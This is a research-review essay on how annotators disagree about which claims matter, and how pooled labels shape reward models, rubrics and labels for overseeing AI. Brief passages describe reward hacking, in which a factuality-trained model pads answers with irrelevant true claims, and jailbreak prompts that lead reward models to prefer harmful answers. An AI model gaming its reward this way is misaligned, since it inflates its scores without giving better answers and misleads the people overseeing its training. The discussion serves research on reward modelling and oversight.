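Both annotators answered "definitely yes" about equally often, though not necessarily for the same tweets. The first annotator marked more tweets as check-worthy only because they answered "probably yes" more often. The annotators seem to differ more in where they set the cut-off than in which claims they think matter most.

The guidelines also allowed for different priorities. A claim could be check-worthy because it was likely to be false, of public interest "and/or" apparently harmful. If one annotator cared more about harm and the other about public interest, both could follow the guidelines and still disagree. Daffara and colleagues give different interpretations of a tweet as an example of genuine disagreement, but the ratings don't show how often annotators disagreed because of interpretation rather than priorities.

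### Education, age and gender

If values differ between social groups, labels might differ between them too. *Towards Automated Fake News Classification*, a 2018 thesis on political claims from the Norwegian university NTNU, is apparently an early study that looked for this. According to Konstantinovskiy and colleagues' summary, annotators with a natural science background agreed with each other about which claims were check-worthy, while those from the humanities and medicine disagreed more among themselves.

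The result is weak evidence about values. Only 264 of the study's 2,100 labelled sentences were kept as high quality, and the summary doesn't include the number of annotators from each background. More disagreement within one group also doesn't show that its priorities differ from another group's. The scientists may have learned to apply definitions the same way.

The results by age suggest that an annotator's background can also affect accuracy. On 35 control claims included to test annotators' skill, scores rose with age, from annotators in their twenties to those in their thirties and then their forties. The older groups also labelled more claims, so they may have had more practice or taken more care.

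Neumann and colleagues studied gender with a larger set of labels. Their TopicMisinfo dataset has 160 claims, 26 of them simple attention checks such as "A circle is round". After removing inattentive workers, they had 1,592 sets of ratings from 27 Americans. The workers rated each claim from 1 to 6 on four questions, including whether fact-checkers should prioritise it and how likely it was to harm some demographic groups more than others. The researchers analysed gender differences only for the question about harm. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, give the average ratings:

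| Topic | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 4.93 | 3.18 | 1.75 |
| Black Americans | 4.86 | 3.73 | 1.13 |
| Illegal immigration | 4.14 | 3.01 | 1.13 |
| LGBTQ issues | 4.96 | 3.96 | 1.00 |
| Health and science | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| Entertainment | 1.04 | 1.36 | −0.32 |

The differences on the first four topics are large, and random clicking wouldn't produce such a pattern. But people of the same gender also gave widely varying ratings, partly because the claims varied. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that gender accounts for about a fifth of the variance on abortion and less than a tenth on each of the other three topics. Gender would therefore be a poor predictor of an annotator's label.

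The sample may also exaggerate the differences. Women provided 31% of the ratings, so if everyone rated about the same number of claims, only eight or nine of the 27 workers were women. Two or three with strong opinions could have shifted the women's average considerably. In the national survey that the researchers used to choose topics, 51% of women and 43% of men said they would be upset if the Supreme Court reduced abortion rights. That gap is modest, although the questions are too different for a direct comparison.

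### Weighing harms and predicting them

Neumann and colleagues expected these differences because women in earlier surveys had, on average, put more weight on equality and social welfare. They suggest that men might worry more about falsehoods that threaten economic stability or personal freedom. But they asked annotators how likely a claim was to harm certain groups, which requires a prediction. A woman and a man could care equally about the harm but answer differently because one expected more people to believe the claim.

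This distinction matters because evidence can settle a disagreement about what will happen, at least in principle, but can't settle how much one harm matters compared with another. Suppose that three annotators must choose between checking the false claim that the tetanus vaccine causes infertility and checking an invented crime figure about immigrants. Each multiplies the number of people they expect a claim to harm by how bad they consider that harm:

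| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expected to refuse the vaccine | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Immigrants expected to suffer abuse | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Weight of a refused vaccine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of an incident of abuse | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Score of the vaccine claim | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Score of the crime claim | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Claim to check first | Vaccine | Crime | Crime |

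Annotators B and C choose the same claim, but for different reasons. A good study showing that about 50 people would refuse the vaccine would change C's choice but not B's. A researcher who saw only the labels would conclude that B and C think alike and that A has different values, when A and C have the same values.

Many disputes about importance probably contain both kinds of disagreement. Several criteria in Sehat and colleagues' *Misinformation as a Harm* are predictions, such as whether a claim will spread or lead people to act. In the COVID-19 pilot, annotators often disagreed about whether a tweet was harmful, and they may have been disagreeing about its effects.

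The distinction is harder to apply because researchers have seldom measured what a particular falsehood does to the people who hear it, so disagreements about harm can last for years even though evidence could settle them. People may also favour predictions that suit their values. Someone who cares a great deal about immigrants, for example, may expect a false claim about them to lead to more abuse than the evidence supports.

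Some values don't depend on harm. An annotator may want to check a minister's false claim because ministers should tell the truth, even if nobody would act on it. Asking annotators only about harm would miss that reason.

### Partisans who check their opponents

According to *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (2023), Allen, Martel and Rand found that users of Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, were more likely to assess political opponents' tweets negatively and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

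Professional fact-checkers evaluated 57 of the tweets that users had flagged as misleading, and at least one agreed with the flag in 86% of cases, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' own business school. Agreement from one fact-checker is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that many partisans find real problems. Martel called partisanship "a good incentive for people to fact-check content".

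Partisans may introduce bias through the posts they don't flag. Suppose 90% of users support the same party, and every user places 90% of their flags on posts from the party they oppose. The larger party's posts would then receive 18% of the flags and the smaller party's 82%, even if both parties misled people equally often and every flag was correct. Requiring support from both sides before a note appears, as Community Notes does, wouldn't fix this, because it can't produce notes on posts that nobody flagged.

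Whether to respect a preference for checking opponents' claims as a value depends on the reason for it. Some people may check opponents because they follow them more closely, or because they expect the opponents' own supporters to be too lenient. That is a reasonable division of labour if the other side does the same. Others may believe that the other party's falsehoods do more damage, which is a prediction that evidence could test. But if an annotator finds a false claim important when it comes from an opponent and trivial when it comes from an equally influential ally, they are rating the claim by which side it benefits.

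Researchers could test whether partisanship affects importance labels by showing annotators identical claims attributed to comparable politicians from different parties. If the labels change with the party, they are a poor guide to which claims matter to the public, even when the annotators sincerely want to expose only one side. That preference could still be a valid finding in a survey of political attitudes.

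Ratings that mark opponents' notes as unhelpful are harder to interpret, because they may reflect distrust of the author as well as judgments about accuracy and importance. Researchers could separate these factors by hiding the author's identity and asking one question about accuracy and another about importance.

### Data that could decide the matter

To find out how much disagreement comes from values, researchers need many annotators per claim, repeat labels from the same people, and reasons for both "yes" and "no". The datasets discussed here have some of these, but none has all of them:

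| Dataset | People per claim | Repeat labels | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish tweets (TrClaim-19) | 3 | None reported | Only for "check-worthy" |
| Italian tweets (WorthIt) | 2 | None reported | None reported |
| TopicMisinfo, without attention checks | About 9 on average | Removed | Only which groups a claim might harm |

Three annotators are too few to show whether the public is divided. If half the public thinks a claim is worth checking, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree a quarter of the time. If nine in ten think so, the three will split 27% of the time. With 100 annotators, researchers could estimate the public's share to within about ten percentage points, provided the annotators resembled the public.

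Some workers rated the same claim more than once, and Neumann and colleagues deleted these few repeat labels as duplicates. This is normal when cleaning data, but keeping the repeats in a separate file would have given at least a rough idea of how consistent the workers were.

Tests of older language models suggest that they can't yet replace the missing annotators. For abortion claims, a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 predicted about twice the gender difference found among the workers, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 predicted almost none. When the prompt didn't mention gender, GPT-3.5's ratings of these claims were much closer to men's than to women's. Newer models may do better, but researchers would need human labels to check.

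Researchers could test this without new labels, because the workers who rated the TopicMisinfo claims for harm also rated how much priority each claim deserved. They could compare women and men who predicted the same harm from the same claim. If women still gave it higher priority, that would suggest different values or cut-offs. If the difference disappeared, different predictions of harm would be the more likely explanation. With only 27 workers the answer would be tentative, but a larger study could use the same two questions.

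## What does a reward model learn from labels that disagree about importance?

A standard reward model learns how often people prefer one answer to another, but not whether a split vote comes from annotators who firmly disagree or from annotators who are each unsure. If annotators disagree about which of two mistakes matters more, the model reduces their votes to one score per answer, and training favours the answer with the higher score.

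Developers usually collect preference labels by showing annotators two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Annotators don't label individual claims, so their views about importance show up only in which answer they choose. Suppose a user asks what causes ringworm. Answer A correctly says that a fungus causes it, but falsely adds that it isn't contagious. Answer B falsely says that a worm causes it, but correctly warns that it spreads through skin contact and shared towels. Annotators who care most about the question asked will tend to choose A, and those who care most about safety will tend to choose B.

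### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap gives a probability closer to 0% or 100%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same amount to every reward leaves them unchanged.

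Suppose 60% of annotators choose A with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate and the reward gap that fits it are:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

r_A − r_B = ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32

Very different populations produce the same gap:

| Population | Votes for A | Reward gap | Same choice if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: 60% choose A with probability 0.9, 40% with probability 0.1 | 58% | 0.32 | 82% |
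| Nearly indifferent: everyone chooses A with probability 0.58 | 58% | 0.32 | 51% |
| Mostly without a view: 16% always choose A, 84% choose at random | 58% | 0.32 | 58% |

The gap of 0.32 doesn't match the preferences of anyone in the divided population. Models fitted separately to the two groups would have gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions. Repeat labels would reveal the difference, but the model is trained only on pooled votes.

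A majority vote makes the preference look stronger. If five randomly chosen annotators vote on each such pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins about 65% of the time and the gap nearly doubles, to 0.61.

Training can further exaggerate a modest majority among annotators, until nearly all users get the same answer. Liu and colleagues describe the usual objective as maximising the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. If the original model gives answers A and B equally often and no others are available, the best policy gives A with odds of e^(gap/τ), where the gap is A's reward minus B's and τ is the strength of the penalty. With a gap of 0.32, users get A 58% of the time when τ = 1 and 96% of the time when τ = 0.1.

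A model could avoid the problem by getting both facts right, which both groups would prefer. Disagreement about importance affects training mainly when the model can't do this, for example because its answer must be short or it doesn't know all the facts.

### Borda count and strongly felt minority concerns

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They prove that when hidden context affects the labels, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit it, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

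With only two answers, the Borda winner is the one with more votes. A third answer can change the result. Suppose answer C repeats B's mistake and B's warning and adds another error, so everyone prefers B to C. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each person always votes the same way, with 60% ranking the answers A, B, C and 40% ranking them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
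|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count. The other answers the developer includes can therefore change which mistake the reward model gives a lower reward.

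Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters falsely said that they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Votes also don't record how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 points. But 80% of the votes would go against mentioning it, so the chatbot would learn to leave it out. A chatbot could learn to omit a warning about a drug interaction in the same way if the warning matters only to the few people who take both drugs.

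A ranking learned from comparisons still normally matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden differences scatter people's judgments by the same amount for every answer. This condition is unlikely to hold for a warning that is vital to a few people and a minor nuisance to everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case.

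Asking annotators for numerical ratings would help in principle, because a model trained to predict ratings learns their average. But one person's 10 may not mean the same as another's, and people with extreme views would gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

### Reward models that predict disagreement

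Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model wasn't told which instruction applied. A standard model trained on this data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model that predicted a range and scored each answer by the bottom of it preferred the harmful answer for 13%. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell only from 68% to 66%.

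The disagreement in that test came from two sets of instructions, so it shows what can happen when a developer merges datasets with different definitions. Disagreement between people who follow the same instructions is closer to the ringworm case. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of disagreement in two datasets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators rating each answer from 1 to 5.

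The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

They then read samples of the divided pairs to find likely causes, and could give a pair more than one:

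| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than careless annotation. That is plausible, but a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement, and they had no repeat labels for estimating carelessness. The last row is the most relevant to claims, but the study didn't separate annotators who missed an error from those who noticed it and thought it less serious.

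The researchers also tested whether reward models could identify divided pairs. "Detection" below is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen pair that people agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
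| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Predicts a mean and a spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicts the share of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

In the worked example, a divided population produced a small reward gap. The Bradley-Terry models here didn't reliably produce small gaps for divided pairs, and using gap size to identify those pairs was slightly worse than guessing. Predicting a spread identified them better without reducing accuracy, but a score of 0.62 still means ranking nearly two in five such comparisons wrongly.

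### Finding the spread with two thresholds

One difficulty is that pairwise votes don't contain enough information to fix the spread. If people's ratings of each answer follow a bell curve, the probability of preferring A is:

P(A is preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here r is now the average rating of an answer, s is its spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability. A gap of 0.2 between the averages with a combined spread of 1 predicts that 58% will choose A, and so does a gap of 2 with a combined spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number never changes the predicted votes.

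Their solution is to judge each answer separately against two fixed thresholds, or anchors, which amounts to calling it bad, middling or good. Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1:

| Answer | Bad | Middling | Good | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divisive | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | about 2 |

The averages are identical, but the shares above each threshold show the spread. Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are always enough if the bell-curve assumption holds. A population split into two opposed camps would not fit a single bell curve, so the method could describe it only roughly.

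In one set of tests with MultiPref, a standard model trained on the share of votes for each answer chose the better answer 71.7% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark. Adding only a spread raised this to 73.2%, and adding the thresholds raised it to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The gain didn't carry over to a second benchmark, where one threshold version scored 58.2% and the standard model 59.3%.

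These results are weak evidence about human disagreement, because the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. Each answer got one automatic score, which the researchers converted into bad, middling or good. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying the judgment of a stronger model. Asking several people to place each answer in one of the three categories would be a better test.

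### When a vote isn't a stable preference

Pairwise votes can also hide agreement. For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions about life in Malaysia. Three people judged three answers to each question and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 questions (79%), at least two answers won majority support, so keeping only the most popular one would have discarded another that most of the three accepted. Their example is the year of independence, which could be 1957 for Malaya or 1963 for the formation of Malaysia.

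Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had at least two majority-supported answers, so the 79% is weak evidence that participants saw merit in different answers. Their written reasons are better evidence. The study also didn't train a reward model, and a reward model could in principle give two good answers nearly equal scores.

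Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic objection that some recorded preferences aren't stable views. People may invent an opinion when asked, or interpret "helpful" differently. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, one annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful prompts, when two prompts had the same meaning, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

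If these problems are common, a reward model that predicts disagreement may learn to represent opinions nobody holds. The third population in the first table is an extreme example, because most of its apparent disagreement comes from people with no view.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. More consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, which the researchers interpret as a bias in the inconsistent ones. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of this pattern. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also accept that many comparisons, especially between clearly good and bad answers, reflect stable preferences.

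An annotator may firmly believe that medical warnings matter most, but have no view on whether a planet's size matters more than its distance from the sun. Developers would need to ask the same people again to find out which opinions are firm.

### Rewards that count true claims

Some developers avoid votes and compute the reward from the claims in an answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a reward whose main part, according to Amatya and colleagues, is:

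S / (1 + T)

T is the number of claims and S is the number that evidence supports. The 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also favours longer answers. For the question about how many planets there are, the formula gives:

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are eight planets" | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 19 other true claims | 20 | 20 | 0.95 |
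| "There are nine planets", plus 19 other true claims | 19 | 20 | 0.90 |

This reward, like the usual factuality score, counts every claim equally, so a long answer that gets the main fact wrong scores far higher than a short correct one.

The reward can include two other parts, one for detail, which grows with the number of supported claims, and one for relevance, which a language model judges. The researchers tried different combinations and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's:

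| Reward | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of claims | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 54.4% |
| All three, with a heavy weight on detail | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail as well as accuracy raised both the number of true claims and the share of claims that were true, but the model did this partly by making general statements that had little to do with the question. This is reward hacking, or earning a higher reward without giving better answers. The relevance score countered it, and accuracy still rose by 23 percentage points.

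Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this method and found that its reward still increased with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because accuracy counted for much more than relevance. About 36% of the model's biographies contained such claims, which was the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. The experiment therefore shows a flaw in the reward, but it doesn't show that training made the model exploit it. Longer training might have had a larger effect, since the researchers used only a tenth of the original training steps.

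Filtering out irrelevant claims before computing the reward would be more direct, but the filter would also remove many relevant claims, which would then earn no credit. In a check against human labels, the language model used as the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

Another approach rewards the model for covering a list of facts that belong in a good answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines this coverage with the share of claims that are true. Irrelevant claims don't improve coverage, but every fact on the list counts equally, so leaving out the cause of ringworm lowers coverage as much as leaving out a minor symptom.

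### Rubrics and who sets the points

A rubric makes importance explicit by giving each criterion a number of points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = points earned, minus penalties / all positive points available

Suppose a rubric for the ringworm question gives 6 points for naming the fungus and 4 for saying that it is contagious. On a scale from 0 to 1, answer A, which only names the fungus, scores 0.6, and answer B, which only says that it is contagious, scores 0.4. If the points were swapped, B would score higher. Annotators can agree completely about which criteria each answer meets because they don't have to judge which omission is worse; whoever set the points has already decided that.

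Giving every criterion equal points is still a decision about importance. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Unequal points can lead to the same error if a rubric has enough easy criteria to outweigh an essential one. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, prevents this by fixing the total weight of each category, so that splitting a category into more checks doesn't make it count for more.

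*Eat Your Precision* (2026) observes that rubrics tend to list many things an answer should contain and few that it should avoid, which rewards padding. Its method uses a language model to raise the penalties until breaking a rule loses an answer at least as many points as it could gain by adding more content. The model, rather than the rubric's author, therefore decides how much breaking a rule matters.

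Even carefully chosen points may not have the intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) explains that a criterion affects a comparison by its weight multiplied by the difference between the two answers' scores on it. If both answers name the fungus, the 6 points for naming it make no difference, and minor criteria decide the winner. In ten tests, the official weights did better than equal weights in four, worse in four and the same in two. Weights learned from data did better than equal weights in nine. But if the data pool the preferences of people who disagree, the learned weights are again a compromise between them.

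### How well experts agree on a rubric

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. These two disagreement rates imply a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is low for trained experts applying written criteria.

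Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their answers. Missing information seems to have mattered more. They disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was also 13% where the medical evidence was uncertain, perhaps because doctors can agree that an answer should acknowledge the uncertainty.

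None of these figures measures whether physicians agree about the points. The physicians judged only whether an answer met a criterion, so a doctor who would give a missing warning 10 points and one who would give it 2 could still count as agreeing perfectly. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two language models as judges. Their kappa was 0.48 for the least important criteria and 0.57 and 0.53 for the two higher levels, but they too judged only whether answers met the criteria, not how much each criterion should count.

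Developers can also discard disputed scores. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two models to score each answer. When they strongly disagree, it replaces the score with the average for other answers to the same prompt, so the model being trained learns nothing from that answer. This makes sense if one judge has made a mistake, but if the judges disagree because one values warnings more, it removes the cases where the choice of values matters.

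### Preferences in general and the importance of claims

None of these studies directly measured how much people disagree about the importance of individual claims and then trained a reward model on their labels.

| Study | What people judged |
|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Which answer was more helpful, or less harmful |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which answer was better overall |
| Fang and colleagues | Which answer was better, with thresholds set by models |
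| Chua and colleagues | Whether each answer was acceptable |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | How good an answer was, or how harmful a prompt was |
| Amatya and colleagues | Whether a claim was supported and relevant |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer met a criterion |

The mathematical results about pooled votes apply to any disagreement, including disagreement about importance, but no one has measured how often disagreement about importance changes a trained model's behaviour. Amatya and colleagues came closest by having annotators label the relevance of single claims. But a relevant claim can still be unimportant, and they used the labels to check a filter, not to train a reward model.

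Researchers could measure it with pairs of answers that are identical except for which claim is wrong, as in the ringworm example. Annotators would choose between the answers, rate how serious each error is, and repeat some of the choices later. Researchers would tell every annotator which claims were false, so a missed error couldn't explain their choices. They could then train a separate reward model on each group's choices and another on everyone's, and compare them to see whose priorities the pooled model had learned.

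## How should labels for overseeing AI systems handle this disagreement?

Labels for overseeing AI systems should record whether there is a problem separately from how serious it is. Evidence can often settle whether an answer contains an error, but deciding how serious the error is raises the same disagreement about which claims matter. That decision may determine whether the answer reaches a user or whether anyone investigates the model, so developers should keep reviewers' individual votes on seriousness, even when they must act on a single verdict.

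Suppose a user asks how long a cold lasts. An AI system correctly answers that most colds clear up within about ten days, and adds that adults with a headache can take up to 8 grams of paracetamol a day. The usual limit is 4 grams, and twice that can damage the liver. Five reviewers check the answer, and all of them notice the error. Three call it minor because the user didn't ask about painkillers. The other two, a nurse and a pharmacist, call it critical, but the majority label is "minor".

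The three annotators who chose "minor" may not know what 8 grams can do, may expect few users to act on the remark, or may think their job is to judge only the answer to the question. The label doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

### When one label covers two standards

In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers judged 200 tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. They agreed 98.5% of the time on whether a call was safe (kappa 0.79) and 95.5% of the time on whether it was correct, but kappa for correctness was only 0.17. One reviewer never marked a call incorrect and the other did so eight times, because they disagreed about calls that differed from the expected one, such as a safer substitute.

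Nearly all the calls were correct, so nine disagreements were enough to bring kappa close to zero. Even so, the reviewers had found an ambiguity that more careful reading wouldn't have removed. The researchers did not rely on the correctness labels and published both reviewers' labels without reconciling them. Both reviewers came from the researchers' lab, so people with less in common might have disagreed more.

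### Working out an annotator's rules from their labels

Developers increasingly use language models to assign safety labels, and these models disagree too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the answers. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones might agree more. The dataset also lacked detailed labelling guidelines, so each model probably had to decide partly for itself what "unsafe" meant.

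The researchers wanted to know what rules each annotator was following without having to ask, since people and models often give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists words and phrases in a safety dataset that bear on safety, and software merges them into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. Software marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average, without judging whether they are harmful.
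3. For each annotator, the researchers fit a simple formula that predicts the annotator's labels from the concepts. One version adds up points for each concept, and the other learns rules such as "unsafe if the user asks about a weapon and the model complies". Both treat a text as safe until something counts against it.
4. The researchers compare the formulas to find rules that one annotator seems to follow and another doesn't.

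As a check, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method identified this difference. But the formulas predicted only 71% to 83% of the five models' labels, so they were wrong about as often as two models disagreed, or more often. Such a formula can suggest why annotators tend to disagree, but it doesn't reliably explain a particular disagreement.

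Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers call the first pattern a failure to follow the task, which better training could fix, and attribute the other two to gaps in the policy, which its writers could fill.

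They recommend deliberation when annotators differ in values, but concede that values and ambiguity are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. In one of their examples, which resembles the paracetamol case, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education tended to call this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. The researchers present this as a difference in perspective, but it is a single conversation, and the groups may simply have disagreed about whether the advice could hurt anyone.

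### How far experts agree about safety research

Some developers hope to automate AI safety research, which would require models that can tell a valuable proposal from a weak one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability with 92 pairs of proposals. In 60% of pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. None of the other models tested clearly beat guessing, which would usually score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs.

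The 77% figure comes from unusually clear cases. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher preferred the same proposal, out of two for the same prompt, as the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would match about 50% of the time.

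| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those given with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least two points | – | 83% |

Discussion alone didn't make researchers agree more with colleagues who hadn't taken part in it. Agreement rose only for preferences held with strong confidence, which were 65 of the 353 compared after discussion. The 83% figure is based on fewer than 20 comparisons. A developer who trains or tests a monitor only on these high-confidence cases learns little about how it handles the rest.

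Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. If the sorting is right, evidence could in principle have settled at least as many disagreements as were caused by different priorities.

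The researchers had little time to find such evidence. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* was announced, calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to focus on this. The three reviewers in the paracetamol case may have made the same mistake. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

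### What a majority vote discards

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined 950 posts in its test set on which the workers disagreed. On 405 of them (42.6%), every worker chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they disagreed only about how serious the problem was. If the labels had been assigned at random in the same overall proportions, at most about a quarter of the disagreements would have been of this kind, so workers seem to have particular trouble agreeing on severity.

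Workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. If each of these was a two-to-one split, taking the majority label discarded about one label in six. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, on the majority labels. Its predictions matched the majority label on 80% of the posts that workers agreed on and 58% of the posts they disputed. On the disputed posts, another 29% of predictions matched the minority label, and the remaining 13% apparently matched no worker's label. The researchers write that roughly 70% of predictions on these posts followed the majority, but that figure seems to include the 13%.

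When the model's prediction matched at least one worker's label, it matched the majority about two thirds of the time, the same rate as picking one of the three workers at random. When it mislabeled a post on the boundary between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was still 71%. Training on the proportions of votes reduced this to 65%, and training a separate predictor for each worker reduced it to about 50%. Neither method produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy on disputed posts, but the researchers measured accuracy against the majority label, which is a strange way to test whether a model has learned minority views.

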